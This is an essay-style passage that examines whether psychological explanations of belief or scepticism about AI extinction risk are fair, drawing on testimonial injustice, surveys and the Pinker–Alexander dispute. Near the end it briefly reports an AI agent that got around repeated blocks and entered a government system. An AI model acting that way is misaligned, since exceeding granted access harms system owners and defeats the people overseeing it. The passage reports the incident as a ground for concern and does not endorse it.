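A label with no legal force can still harm a person by making others stop listening to them. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker defines testimonial injustice as giving a speaker less credibility than she deserves because of prejudice. One of her examples comes from *To Kill a Mockingbird*, in which an all-white jury disbelieves Tom Robinson, a black man who is telling the truth. An honest mistake about a speaker's reliability is unfortunate, but Fricker does not count it as testimonial injustice.

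Mental illness is an obvious source of such prejudice. In *Delusions shape our reality*, the philosopher Lisa Bortolotti (2024) asks why a delusion should disqualify a speaker from further engagement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a person with some delusions may still be able to produce and share knowledge on other matters, so dismissing everything she says can be unfair. If a safety researcher with bipolar disorder reports that a model behaved strangely in a test, and her manager ignores the report because of her diagnosis instead of checking the test logs, that is a clear case of testimonial injustice.

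Most people whom critics have called deluded or psychotic have no known diagnosis, so the case has to rest on a prejudice against "doomers". Fricker allows for such local prejudices. She imagines scientific journal referees who are dogmatically hostile to a research method and so give too little credit to anyone who uses it. A listener who ignores Priya's evidence because "those people are all mentally ill" also gives her too little credit.

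A sceptic who has heard the argument for AI risk and thinks it weak does nobody an injustice by saying so, even rudely. The speaker's existing credibility also matters. Hubinger's estimate reached senators and a vast audience, and a listener could reasonably think the public gave it too much weight. Believers also commit the injustice they complain of when they assume that any sceptic must be in denial, and so don't check what the sceptic says about a badly built sandbox.

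Marcus shows how a sceptic can dispute a belief without pathologizing the person who holds it. He thinks the prediction of extinction by 2030 is absurd, but before arguing against it he defends Coxon from false claims about the length of his career and from a thread that called him a Democratic operative without real evidence. He believes Coxon's account of what many people at OpenAI and Anthropic think, because Coxon was in a position to know, but he considers some of Coxon's other claims speculative or outside his expertise.

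## What the evidence shows about why people worry or do not

Psychological explanations of belief in AI risk are claims about causes, so researchers could test them, but hardly anyone has. Most of the evidence comes from surveys that measured personality and attitudes to AI at the same time, so they can rarely show which came first.

### Four possible links between distress and the belief

A finding that people who believe in AI risk are more anxious than people who don't could have several explanations, which make different predictions. Critics usually assume that the anxiety caused the belief, but the belief may have caused the anxiety, or something else may have caused both. There may also be no real link, for instance if anxious believers were more willing than calm ones to fill in the questionnaire.

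| Possible link | What researchers should find |
|---|---|
| Distress causes the belief | Anxious people are more likely to adopt the belief later, and treating their anxiety lowers their p(doom) |
| The belief causes distress | People feel worse after hearing a convincing case for AI risk than after hearing about something else |
| A third factor causes both | The link disappears when researchers compare people who are alike in that factor |
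| No link | In a representative sample, believers are no more distressed than anyone else |

A third factor, such as job insecurity, can make distress appear to cause belief in AI risk. Suppose, using invented figures, that 200 of 1,000 workers have insecure jobs. Half of those 200 are distressed and half believe in AI risk. Of the 800 with secure jobs, a tenth are distressed and a tenth believe in AI risk. Within each group, distressed workers are no more likely than the others to hold the belief. But in the whole sample, 32% of distressed workers hold it, compared with 15% of the rest. A critic who hadn't asked about jobs might conclude that distress doubles the chance of believing in AI risk, though in this example it has no effect.

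A treatment trial would be more informative than another survey. Researchers could offer therapy to half of a group of anxious believers now and to the other half in six months, and compare their p(doom)s in the meantime. If the treated half felt much better but gave the same estimates as the other half, anxiety was probably not sustaining the belief. Nobody seems to have run such a trial, or to have measured people's moods before they first heard of AI risk and then tracked who came to believe in it.

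### Personality and mood among the public

The closest thing to a direct test is *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, by Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano. In June 2023 they recruited 402 Americans through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and paid them $12 each. Hedrih (2026) describes the procedure in *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*. One randomly chosen group talked to a chatbot for at least ten minutes before the survey, and the other group went straight to the questions. The survey covered attitudes to AI, personality, social skills, self-esteem, loneliness and any mental health diagnosis.

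Most participants disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world". Lonelier people and those higher in neuroticism, a tendency towards worry and low mood, had less favourable views of AI's large-scale impact. So did people who were less agreeable or less comfortable with technology. These results fit the idea that mood affects opinions about AI. However, the study's abstract gives only the direction of the links, not their size, so neuroticism might account for much of the difference in people's views or hardly any of it.

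The wording is also a problem, because someone prone to worry is more likely to agree with almost any statement that begins "I worry that". Agreement doesn't show how likely people think a risk is, since they can worry a great deal about something they think very unlikely. The random assignment applied only to the chatbots, so it doesn't help separate cause from effect.

*Attitudes towards AI* cites research in which neurotic people found a lifelike android eerier than other people did, which gave some reason to expect them to dislike AI. Newer studies of personality mostly deal with more ordinary concerns than extinction. In *Personality, usage, and perceptions of AI in medical education*, a study of medical students in China, more neurotic students were more concerned about privacy and data security. The regression coefficient was 0.05 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.09), so the data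 are compatible with almost no association.

"AI anxiety" often means something other than fear of an existential catastrophe. *Artificial intelligence literacy, artificial intelligence anxiety, and career optimism*, a study of music students, used a scale that includes anxiety about learning to use AI and about losing one's job to it. Students who knew more about AI were less anxious, with a correlation of −0.32, so knowledge accounted for about a tenth of the variation in anxiety. A student could score very high on this scale because she expects to lose her job to AI, even if she sees no chance of such a catastrophe.

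Some people say that their beliefs about AI led to their distress. In interviews for *Effects of Large Language Model–Based Offerings on the Well-Being of Students*, one student said "We are doomed" and described despair because "we are not a match for AI". Another thought that people's growing dependence on ChatGPT might end humanity. These students may be right about why they feel as they do, but people are not always good judges of this, and someone who was already miserable might also blame AI.

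Other studies suggest possible third factors. *Conditional Values* (2026) compared attitudes to AI across countries and found that the best predictor of a favourable view was a general belief in the benefits of science and technology. But leaving out the question about this belief made the study's statistical model only slightly less accurate. Given one person who viewed AI favourably and one who didn't, the model correctly identified which was which about two percentage points less often, though other questions may have captured some of the same optimism. A person who distrusts technology in general might be both unhappy about the modern world and afraid of AI, without either feeling causing the other.

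Expecting the world to end soon could work the same way. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) reports research in which this expectation affected how people responded to both climate change and AI. Someone who already thinks the end is near may find AI a plausible way for it to happen. That would be a weakness in their reasoning about AI, but it is different from an anxiety disorder, and treating their anxiety might not change it.

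The number of people who hold the belief also limits how much of it mental illness could explain. In October 2025 the polling company YouGov asked 1,770 American adults how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53% said somewhat or very likely, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). About one American adult in five has an anxiety disorder in a given year. Even if all of them had answered that way, they would make up well under half of the 53%.

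This doesn't rule out milder influences on mood, and an answer to a pollster may reflect very little thought. The contrast with Guingrich and Graziano's results is also hard to interpret, because the questions were different and more than two years had passed. In October, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported on a newer poll in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. It found that 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast. But a Minnesota truck driver they interviewed was mainly worried about self-driving trucks.

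### The mental health of AI safety researchers

Critics who call belief in AI risk a symptom usually mean the people who work on it or write about it, and there is even less evidence about them. In 2024, AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, surveyed alignment researchers and effective altruists about their personalities. (Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money.) Such a survey can show whether researchers are more neurotic than average, but not whether they already were when they took up the subject.

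No study seems to have compared people who work on AI risk with cancer researchers or climate scientists, who also spend their working lives thinking about disasters. Such a comparison would help separate the effects of the subject from those of the people it attracts. No study seems to have tested Valentine's idea about early trauma either, and the poll under his post isn't a substitute because readers chose whether to vote.

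Self-selection can have a very large effect on surveys about AI risk. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk gave a median probability of about 50% for extinction or severe disempowerment. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. The questions differed slightly and AI advanced between the two surveys, but much of the gap probably comes from who chooses to attend such an event. Anyone who gave the audience a personality test would therefore learn more about people who go to talks on AI risk than about people who believe in it.

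### What AI researchers in general believe

The 5% figure comes from the AI Impacts surveys that Katja Grace led in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In the 2023 survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) found that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. The 5% was the median answer to one version of the question. A minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean for that version to 16.2%.

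The latest round, in 2024, had 1,580 respondents, mostly academics with no company affiliation, according to Alexander. More than half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72% thought safety research should have a higher priority.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to how the question behind these figures was framed. Researchers who worry about extinction might also be more willing to spend time on a survey about the future of AI. If only 20% of all researchers would give a figure of 10% or more, but they were three times as likely as the others to reply, they would make up 43% of respondents. Grace thinks misunderstandings have led people to underestimate the surveys, and she answers the main objections in AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

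For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues invited 99,516 researchers who had published AI papers to take a survey in June and July 2024, and analysed 4,260 responses. They avoided asking for probabilities, which they think hide how uncertain researchers are. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4% of the answers were about existential risk and another 4.0% were about alignment and control, compared with 10.6% about malicious use and 8.8% about misinformation. When asked to weigh AI's benefits against its risks, 87% of researchers thought the benefits were at least as great.

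Both sets of results can be right. A homeowner may say that her biggest worry about her house is the heating bill, even if she thinks there is a 5% chance that the house will burn down one day. The 3.4% figure is therefore no evidence that other researchers consider the risk negligible. But it is good evidence that few of them are preoccupied with it, and against the claim that the whole field is terrified.

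O'Donovan and colleagues also found that about half of the researchers agreed that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is inevitable. (Definitions vary, but the term usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work.) Of those who agreed, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who didn't. A purely emotional explanation would not predict this difference, but we should expect it if people reason from the first premise of the argument for AI risk, that developers will build such systems. The evidence isn't conclusive, since a taste for science fiction could encourage both opinions.

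Researchers' concern may have grown since 2024. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. A researcher could favour that policy because of worries about unemployment or cyberattacks.

### Why worry outside the community matters

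If childhood trauma or the social life of Berkeley produced belief in AI risk, the belief should be rare among people with neither. Hundreds of academics who have never attended a Secular Solstice give the risk a probability of 10% or more. Some officials are worried too. In Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a majority of the national security professionals surveyed thought that the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe had reached or passed the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. (The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported that survey.)

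Evidence of this kind weakens explanations based on one community's psychology but doesn't rule them out, because outsiders may have adopted the belief from insiders. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was a bestseller, and a professor who gives a figure of 10% may be repeating what he read there or heard from a colleague. Researchers would need to know whether outsiders had examined the arguments themselves or deferred to people who had.

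Psychology could also explain how strongly some people hold the belief. The median estimate was 5% among AI researchers and 50% at the Harvard event, so both groups consider the risk non-negligible, but their estimates differ tenfold. A shared mood, a shared circle of friends or a greater willingness to follow long arguments could account for some of the difference, as could better knowledge of the subject. A critic who attributes belief in AI risk to the community's habits would do better to ask why its members put the risk at 50% than why they don't put it at zero.

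### Testing the claim of a corporate plot

Alexander's essay on whether AI safety is a corporate plot shows how to test a claim about motives. He considers three motives that critics suggest: publicity, distraction from the harm that AI does now, and rules that burden smaller competitors. All three depend on owning or working for an AI company, so they make two predictions that anyone can check:

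1. People with no stake in an AI company should rarely give the warning.
2. People who now have a stake should not have given it before they had one.

The 2024 AI Impacts survey is evidence against the first prediction, because most of its respondents were academics. Alexander points to people who have left the companies. Paul Christiano, for example, quit OpenAI in 2021 to start an alignment research nonprofit and later put the chance of doom soon after human-level AI at 50%.

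Dario Amodei's early views are evidence against the second. Alexander's account of them starts in 2013, when Amodei was already discussing the danger. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, Amodei said on a podcast that he feared companies would neglect safety in an arms race. The same year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, as an adviser. Hedley proposed a coalition of AI labs that would eventually work with an international body. He later told the *New Yorker* that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept going back to how the company could raise more money.

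Researchers were also familiar with AI risk before OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked four groups of experts when they expected highly capable AI and what risks they saw in it (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016).

Alexander doesn't use another finding from O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, that researchers who worked in companies were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. If frightening the public were good for business, and employees went along with it, we would expect the opposite.

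Alexander's evidence refutes the idea that the companies invented the danger, but he claims a little more than it shows. He writes that people at AI companies are no more likely to raise the alarm than people who were never at one. His list of well-known names can't establish that, because it doesn't compare how common alarm is in the two groups. The companies may also sincerely believe in the danger and mention it more often when it helps them. Testing that would require comparing when they issue warnings with, say, when they raise money.

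The value of Anthropic's shares can't explain Amodei's 13 years of concern, but a critic could still explain it by his temperament. Alexander's own description of Amodei at OpenAI as "anxious to the point of paranoia" about releasing the company's work would support that explanation. However, a lasting temperament and lasting reasons would both produce a consistent record. To tell them apart, the critic would have to check whether Amodei is equally alarmed about other things, or whether his estimates change with evidence about AI.

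### Why some people do not worry

People who believe in AI risk have their own psychological explanations for scepticism, usually denial, normalcy bias or self-interest. They seldom offer more evidence than their opponents do.

If sceptics were in denial about a truth too painful to accept, they should avoid the subject and become upset when someone raises it. No study seems to have tested this. Pinker and LeCun, two of the best-known sceptics, fit the description badly, since they have argued about AI risk in public for years. A believer could answer that arguing so much is a form of denial. But then both silence and argument would count as denial, and the explanation would be as hard to test as Valentine's.

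SmarterArticles describes what looks more like denial among believers. Many Americans tell pollsters that AI will probably destroy humanity, but keep using it. In the YouGov survey, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. But using AI despite this belief needn't be irrational, because one person who stops loses a useful tool and does nothing to prevent extinction.

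Normalcy bias is the tendency to assume that things will go on much as they always have, even when there are signs of disaster. Some evidence that people underestimate change in AI comes from *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), which scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. The general public and "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events, expected AI to advance too slowly. AI experts did better but also expected too little progress. The leaders of AI companies expected slightly faster progress than occurred.

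Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, a charity that encourages people to work on AI risk, and he admits that his own forecasts were too slow. His results fit normalcy bias, but they also fit a sensible policy of expecting new technology to disappoint, which had worked well for superforecasters in other fields. They concern the speed of progress, so they bear on the first premise of the argument for AI risk and not on whether people can control the result. The people with the most money at stake made the most accurate forecasts, which weakens the case for dismissing forecasts because of the forecaster's financial interests.

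Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, has described resisting the argument. He had come across it years before he began to warn of catastrophe in 2023, but thought human-level AI was probably decades away or more. He has said that it was hard to accept that his life's work might be dangerous, and that researchers naturally prefer to think their work is good for the world. ChatGPT changed his mind about how much time was left, and he also began to think about his grandchild's future.

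Bengio's account is credible, partly because it is unflattering, but it is one man's memory of his own motives. He became worried and now attributes his earlier calm to comfort, much as Valentine stopped being afraid and now attributes his earlier fear to pain. People who change their minds may tend to find psychological causes for the opinion they gave up and good reasons for the one they hold now. Bengio's history can't show that LeCun is protecting his self-image any more than Valentine's can show that other believers are traumatised.

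Bengio also expected human-level AI to take a long time, which was a respectable reason not to worry. He changed his view when the evidence about timing changed. A psychologist who attributed his earlier calm entirely to pride in his work would leave out this expectation, which was the part of the explanation that turned out to matter.

Self-interest is easier to investigate than denial, because investments and employers are often public. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, published in the newsletter Model Republic, Johnston (2026) used AI tools to collect more than 10,000 tweets attacking people who warn about AI. He sorted the tweets into nine lines of attack, including the charge that effective altruism is a "doomer cult", and found that each became much more common right after Coxon resigned. Many of the accounts had ties to the White House, to political groups that the AI industry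 supports, or to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

Johnston writes as an advocate. He refers to the posters' "less-than-pure motivations" and thinks that the accusation of running a paid campaign "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets". He searched for particular attacks and then looked at who had made them, but he didn't do the same for accounts that promote warnings about AI, so he can't show that industry ties are more common on one side. The surge after September 8 isn't evidence of coordination, because a post that so many people saw would draw many replies from people who disagreed with it.

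Alexander's two predictions apply just as well to scepticism about AI risk. If money explained it, people without a stake in AI would rarely be sceptics, but Johnston himself names several active critics with no known industry ties. They include Mike Adams, who calls himself the "Health Ranger", and Jim Stewartson, a left-wing commentator who regards safety fears as industry hype. Pinker, a university professor, was publicly unworried in 2015. The theory that the industry invented this scepticism therefore fails for much the same reason as the theory that it invented the risk.

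A financial interest could still influence some people's opinions, and this could explain why company researchers are more likely to think the public worries too much. But there are at least two other explanations. People who think AI is dangerous may avoid jobs at AI companies, in which case their opinion affects where they work rather than the reverse. Or daily work on the systems may show researchers that some popular fears are unfounded.

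A better test would follow researchers as they moved between universities and companies, and check whether their estimates changed after they received shares. Owning shares doesn't predict how every employee behaves. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July letter asking for ways to slow the work he is paid to do.

Money may better explain who gets heard than what anyone believes. A venture capital firm can help a sceptic's post reach millions of people even if the sceptic has never met an investor. Johnston acknowledges that many well-funded groups are also working to spread the message about AI risk, and the people who wrote that message may be as sincere as the sceptic.

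## How to tell a fair observation from an evasion

Hardly anyone has tested the psychological explanations of belief in AI risk, or of scepticism about it, but people will keep offering them, and some are fair. A friend who says "you look exhausted, put the forecasts away" isn't dodging an argument, but a commentator who calls believers paranoid and then changes the subject probably is. Five questions help to tell such remarks apart.

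### The five questions

1. *Is the conclusion about the person's wellbeing or about the risk?* A doctor can conclude that Lena, who lives below the dam, needs more sleep without knowing anything about dams. Nobody can conclude from her insomnia that the dam is sound. If the doctor stops at the sleep, she hasn't tried to answer Lena's argument, and it would be silly to complain that she failed.

2. *Has the critic answered the argument, either first or somewhere else?* Once a critic has given reasons to reject a premise, it is natural to ask why other people accept it. Nobody can repeat a whole case in every post, so an answer given elsewhere counts. It can go out of date, though, as Pinker's 2015 remark about slow progress has.

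3. *Is there evidence about this person or group?* Some people in every field exaggerate to get attention, which doesn't show that Coxon did. Evidence would be something like a record of false alarms about phone masts, or estimates that rise in bad weeks and fall in good ones. A blogger can manage with less than the Goldwater Rule demands of psychiatrists, but not with nothing.

4. *Would the critic accept the same explanation of their own side?* Someone who says that believers are worried because it makes them feel important should consider whether sceptics are calm because it makes them feel superior. An explanation can be true of one side only, but then the critic needs evidence of the difference. (Ng's letter on the psychology of alarm does well here, since he declared his own motives in it.)

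5. *Does the listener depend on the speaker's word?* If the listener can't check the argument, the speaker's reliability is a proper subject. This is the best defence of Duncan, who thinks the rationalists' history matters because people from that community now ask for public trust on AI.

The answers don't add up to a score. If the doctor concludes only that Lena needs sleep, the other four questions hardly matter. A critic who has never looked at the argument for AI risk can still fairly point out that a witness has a long record of false alarms, as long as the critic concludes only that this witness's word is weak evidence.

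### What Alexander complained of and what Pinker denied

On September 20, 2026, twelve days after Coxon resigned, Scott Alexander wrote on X that Steven Pinker had "done enough calling us paranoid and preposterous" and challenged him to a public debate. In another post that day, he wrote that Pinker's main contributions to the public discussion were saying, or boosting others who said, that "we're only scared of AI because we're male", that people who live "unconventional lifestyles" can't be trusted, that they are paranoid, and that they deserve to be laughed out of the room.

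A critic who calls a claim "preposterous" has at least said something about the claim, which can be preposterous whoever makes it, whereas "paranoid" describes the person making it.

Pinker (2026) replied six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. He declined to debate because he thinks debates reward zingers and depend on who is in the audience. In the only one he had done, which his side won, Malcolm Gladwell opened by calling his hair effeminate. He apologised for any inadvertent offence, praised Alexander's brilliance and integrity, and said he had never called him names like "paranoid". He still thought most of the doom scenarios preposterous, beginning with the paperclip maximizer, but wrote that "attacking an idea should not be confused with attacking a person".

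That principle is right, and defenders of AI risk belief appeal to it too. But Pinker's denial is narrower than the accusation. Alexander complained about what Pinker says of "us", and Pinker replied that he hadn't insulted Alexander. Alexander also complained about remarks that Pinker had boosted, which Pinker could have done without writing any insults himself.

Pinker's writing over the years supports part of the complaint. The charge about being male has the best support, because he remarked in 2015 that AI dystopias project an "alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. Although the grammatical subject is dystopias, the remark is also about the people who imagine them, since only people can project. But he did not say there that believers are scared *only* because they are male, and he also gave an argument on the merits.

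He has also criticised the group Alexander belongs to. In the 2023 remarks that Marginal Revolution quoted, he described discussions of the threat as "unmoored" from evolutionary biology, "real AI" and the history of technology. That criticism is about content, and anyone can check it by looking at what the discussions draw on. He added that the people involved share a bad habit of reasoning, "not to mention membership", with parts of the rationalist and effective altruist communities. The habit is relevant if they have it, but the shared membership matters only if a reader is treating the number of people who hold the view as evidence and needs to know how many of them reached it independently.

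The charge about lifestyles is harder to settle. The accusation, as Pinker quotes it, doesn't mention a particular post. Alexander wrote in October that some of Pinker's social media posts had frustrated him, and Pinker later agreed that social media posts had provoked the challenge, but this doesn't establish what the posts said about anyone's private life. A reader who hasn't seen them has to rely on the word of Alexander, who was angry at the time. This part of the charge is therefore unproved, though Pinker's denial about name-calling doesn't refute it.

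If Pinker did share a remark of that kind, it would do badly on most of the questions. It would need evidence that living in an unusual household makes someone worse at judging the alignment problem. It would be relevant only to listeners who were accepting the believers' claims on trust. And Pinker would be unlikely to accept a similar remark about his own side, since he tells the story about his hair to show how little such debates achieve.

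Pinker's best defence would be that he had answered the argument elsewhere, which is true. In 2022 he argued at length with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson about whether language models would keep improving, in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*. Hanania also published a series of Pinker's emails on the subject, along with his own, in *Pinker on alignment and intelligence*. Alexander was therefore wrong to describe the attacks as Pinker's main contribution. But the insult is no more informative because Pinker made arguments elsewhere, since someone who saw only the shared insult would not have seen them.

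### The arguments they exchanged

Alexander's October letter addressed the four arguments in Pinker's letter before turning to what he called "directly impugning your honor." Lewis would have approved of that order. Alexander also admitted that he had proposed a debate because challenging Pinker to a duel is illegal in California, rather than to find the truth.

Pinker's first argument, which is about what intelligence is, goes roughly like this:

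1. Doom scenarios treat intelligence as a single quantity that increases from animals to dull people to clever people, and then to a superintelligence that knows everything.
2. In fact any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others.
3. Such a system can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.
4. So nobody can get to an all-knowing machine by extending the line upwards.

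Alexander replied that his argument doesn't require intelligence to be a single quantity or a machine to know everything. He argued that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that later models will be more intelligent still and will at some point surpass humans. He expects the improvement to level off eventually, but sees no compelling reason to think it will do so just below human level. He reminded Pinker that in 2022 sceptics had emphasized GPT-3's failure to say how many trophies are on a table if someone puts down two and then adds another. GPT-4 could do it, and a model slightly beyond GPT-6 has since solved Navier–Stokes, a famous problem about fluid flow.

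He also answered the claim that abilities are separate. Animal species that do well on one kind of mental task tend to do well on others. Among successive AI models, the best translators are also the best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics, often without specific training in those skills.

Alexander has the stronger argument on whether AI will become more capable, which is the first premise of the argument for AI risk. Pinker's point about experiments holds up better. A system could beat every biologist at designing experiments and still have to wait three weeks for the cells to grow. The correlation between abilities doesn't show how much such delays would slow a superintelligence, or whether they would give people time to stop it. People can study both questions without deciding whether Alexander is paranoid.

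### "Stubborn" and "taking it personally"

Both men also explained each other. After listing Pinker's sceptical statements from 2019, 2022 and 2023, Alexander wrote that "at this point I feel like you're just being stubborn". This is a psychological explanation of why someone does not worry, so it deserves the same treatment as the charge of paranoia. (Alexander is a psychiatrist, but stubbornness isn't a diagnosis.)

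Alexander's charge that Pinker is stubborn holds up fairly well. Alexander had answered the argument first, and he had dated evidence about Pinker in particular. The evidence is a little thinner than he suggests, because in 2023 Pinker said he doubted that AI would "improve exponentially", and something can improve a great deal without doing that. Stubbornness is also not the only possible explanation, since a man who believes that intelligence is not a quantity will keep doubting that it can increase without limit, whether or not he is stubborn. If the same charge were made against his own side, Alexander would presumably say that believers have kept their view because events keep supporting it, but to show that he would have to go back to the events.

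Pinker explained Alexander more gently, writing that he was taking criticisms of a set of claims "personally". Alexander's talk of duels and honour supports this, and he would probably not deny it. But people can take a remark personally whether or not it is personal, so the observation doesn't show whether Pinker's remark was.

### Pinker's November essay

Pinker published a much longer reply on November 23. He titled its first part "Really? Really?", after the words Alexander had imagined saying to him on stage. Pinker begins with the grimmer ending of *AI 2027*, the scenario Alexander co-wrote, in which an AI releases a dozen biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. He notes that Alexander has put the chance of human extinction from AI at between one in five and one in three, which makes it likelier than Marco Rubio winning the Republican nomination in 2028.

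This is mockery, but it is aimed at a forecast. A reader can also find a flaw in it without knowing either man. Pinker says the authors' single most likely year was 2027, "about six weeks from now", which could lead a hasty reader to conclude that they expected everyone to die that year. But the passage he has just quoted puts the killing in mid-2030.

In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, which judges the contest in the novelist's voice, Robbins (2026) reports that Pinker calls Alexander's probabilities "moods with decimal points". The phrase could mean that nobody has a reliable method for calculating such a number, which is a fair criticism and applies to everybody's numbers. Or it could mean that Alexander's mood produced his estimate, in which case Pinker would need evidence that the estimate varies with the mood.

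If a 25% estimate of extinction risk is a mood with a number attached, the sceptic's view may be a mood too. Someone who calls extinction preposterous is giving it a very low probability, and has no better method for arriving at one.

Robbins reports that Pinker and Alexander agree on more than their tone suggests. Both think AI is dangerous and want it regulated, and neither wants to ban it outright, although Alexander would consider a permanent ban on machines smarter than people if alignment research failed. One disagreement is over the fourth premise, whether people could stop such a system. Pinker thinks we are protected because AI runs on chips and electricity that people supply, while Alexander expects people to hand over control.

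In the same piece Robbins complains that "the public sees a frightened man and a calm man" and has little idea what they disagree about. This is perhaps the main harm done by the personal side of the quarrel. Readers who remember who was called paranoid and who was called stubborn may not remember the point about electricity. Four days after the essay appeared, Pinker was a guest on a podcast, and the questions listed by Shermer (2026), in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up*, were all about the subject: whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power, what "superintelligence" means, and where the estimates of extinction come from.

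### Marcus on Coxon

Two days after Coxon's resignation, Gary Marcus condemned the attempts to "assassinate Coxon's character" and then rejected Coxon's forecast. He called it absurd to describe Coxon as an entry-level employee, since Coxon had spent more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI. Johnston describes long threads "exposing" people who warn about AI, and tabloid articles that he suspects were planted.

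Marcus accepted Coxon's word only on what people inside the companies think, and complained that the media rarely make this distinction. Coxon has no special authority on how a war between people and machines would go, so claims about that need an argument. Coxon hadn't published one, so Marcus turned to the book by Yudkowsky and Soares, presuming that Coxon relied on something similar. Even assuming that the machines wanted to take over, were superintelligent and could not be unplugged, he found the book's account of how everyone would die unconvincing.

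Marcus is not always so careful. He writes that "Doomers" seem to know "not the slightest thing about how war works", but he would need to know a good deal about the members of this large group to support that claim. He also says that investors "toss in billions more" whenever believers raise the alarm. If so, believers have a reason to choose their words differently, but the machines would be no less dangerous.

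### Blashki's patient

Grant Blashki, a physician at the University of Melbourne, had a patient who told him, half smiling, "I think I've got anxiety about AI." *‘I think I have AI anxiety’* (Blashki, 2026) is entirely about a person's state of mind, but it isn't evasive. Blashki saw a persistent unease, with no panic attack or clinical anxiety, and he didn't call it an illness. He concludes that anxiety about AI "is not irrational".

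He advises people to work out what they are worried about, read fewer alarming headlines, learn how AI works in their own field and ask who is responsible when it goes wrong. He finds that worries usually ease once they become specific. That seems true of most of the worries he discusses, such as jobs, privacy and fake videos, but it may be less true of extinction, because knowing the details doesn't make it more comforting.

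Blashki says in passing that the more immediate risks from AI agents tend to be "practical rather than dramatic", such as poor security. That claim is about AI, not the patient, so it needs its own support. He gives some, citing a social network for AI agents that exposed thousands of email addresses.

A therapist called Ryan takes a similar approach in Futurism's *AI Anxiety*. She tells clients that "this is still anxiety", which therapists know how to treat, and suggests that they approach AI slowly instead of avoiding it. The article correctly objects that this does nothing about the technology itself, but a therapist's job is to help the client. The objection would be stronger if Ryan told her clients that they would feel better because AI is safe. Gradual exposure cures a fear of spiders partly because the spiders turn out to be harmless, but using a chatbot can't show whether a future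 superintelligence would be harmless.

Doctors can argue about the risk too. *Physicians for AI Safety* (2026), which Armitage wrote with a psychiatrist and another physician, urges the profession to act against severe harm from AI. It begins with an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending in June 2026, found ways around repeated blocks and got into an Australian government system. The three writers' medical training qualifies them to speak about illness but gives them no special authority on AI agents. The evidence that matters on agents is the incident itself, which other people can investigate.

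### The objection that nobody has time

The best objection to all this is that it would take too much work. People hear alarming theories all the time, about vaccines, asteroids, currencies and the magnetic poles, and nobody is obliged to answer each one in full. Spending 20 hours on each of 100 theories a year would be a full-time job. Cegłowski's outside argument, that we can judge a strange belief partly by the people who hold it, is an attempt to deal with this problem.

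The objection is correct, and it even justifies using people's manner as a rough filter. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 of 1,000 alarming theories are true, and that a busy reader ignores any theory whose supporters seem unhinged to her. She discards 900 of the 990 false theories, but also 4 of the 10 true ones. She now has 96 theories to read instead of 1,000, and 6 of them are true. A theory she reads is therefore about six times as likely to be true as one picked at random from the original set.

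But she hasn't learned that the 904 theories in the bin are false. Each has roughly a 1 in 226 chance of being true, and she doesn't know which four she has lost. What she can honestly say about any of them is limited:

| What she may say | What she may not say on the same basis |
|---|---|
| "I have not examined this." | "There is nothing in it." |
| "Most warnings of this kind fail, so I start with a low estimate." | "This warning is false." |
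| "They seem frightened, and I don't want to rely on their word." | "They are frightened, so their argument is bad." |
| "I'm leaving this to people who know more about AI." | "I have seen through it." |

Lack of time is a much better excuse for saying nothing about AI risk than for publicly calling believers traumatised or deluded. Someone who calls them that has made a claim of her own and has evidently found time to think about them, so she can also find time to examine their premises. The excuse is also weaker for some people than for others. A bus driver can ignore AI risk altogether, but a senator about to vote on a pause can't.

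A sensible filter should also readmit a theory when people better placed to judge it take it seriously. Alexander cites the concern that AI researchers expressed in the 2024 survey. Those researchers may be mistaken, but the behavior of a few people in Berkeley isn't a reason to dismiss them. Very few of the other theories that the filter excludes have support like that.

It is fair to reject an argument quickly if the argument itself fails. Years before their quarrel, Alexander wrote that it was a mistake to have "lost all respect" for Pinker over his views on AI (the passage is preserved on a page of quotations called *Steven Pinker*). He recommended treating Pinker as a "black box" that produces ideas for others to evaluate. If half of those ideas are wrong, he wrote, it is best for them to be *obviously* wrong, so that readers can reject them and move on. By that rule, a sceptic may dismiss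 the paperclip maximizer in one sentence, as long as that sentence addresses the thought experiment itself.

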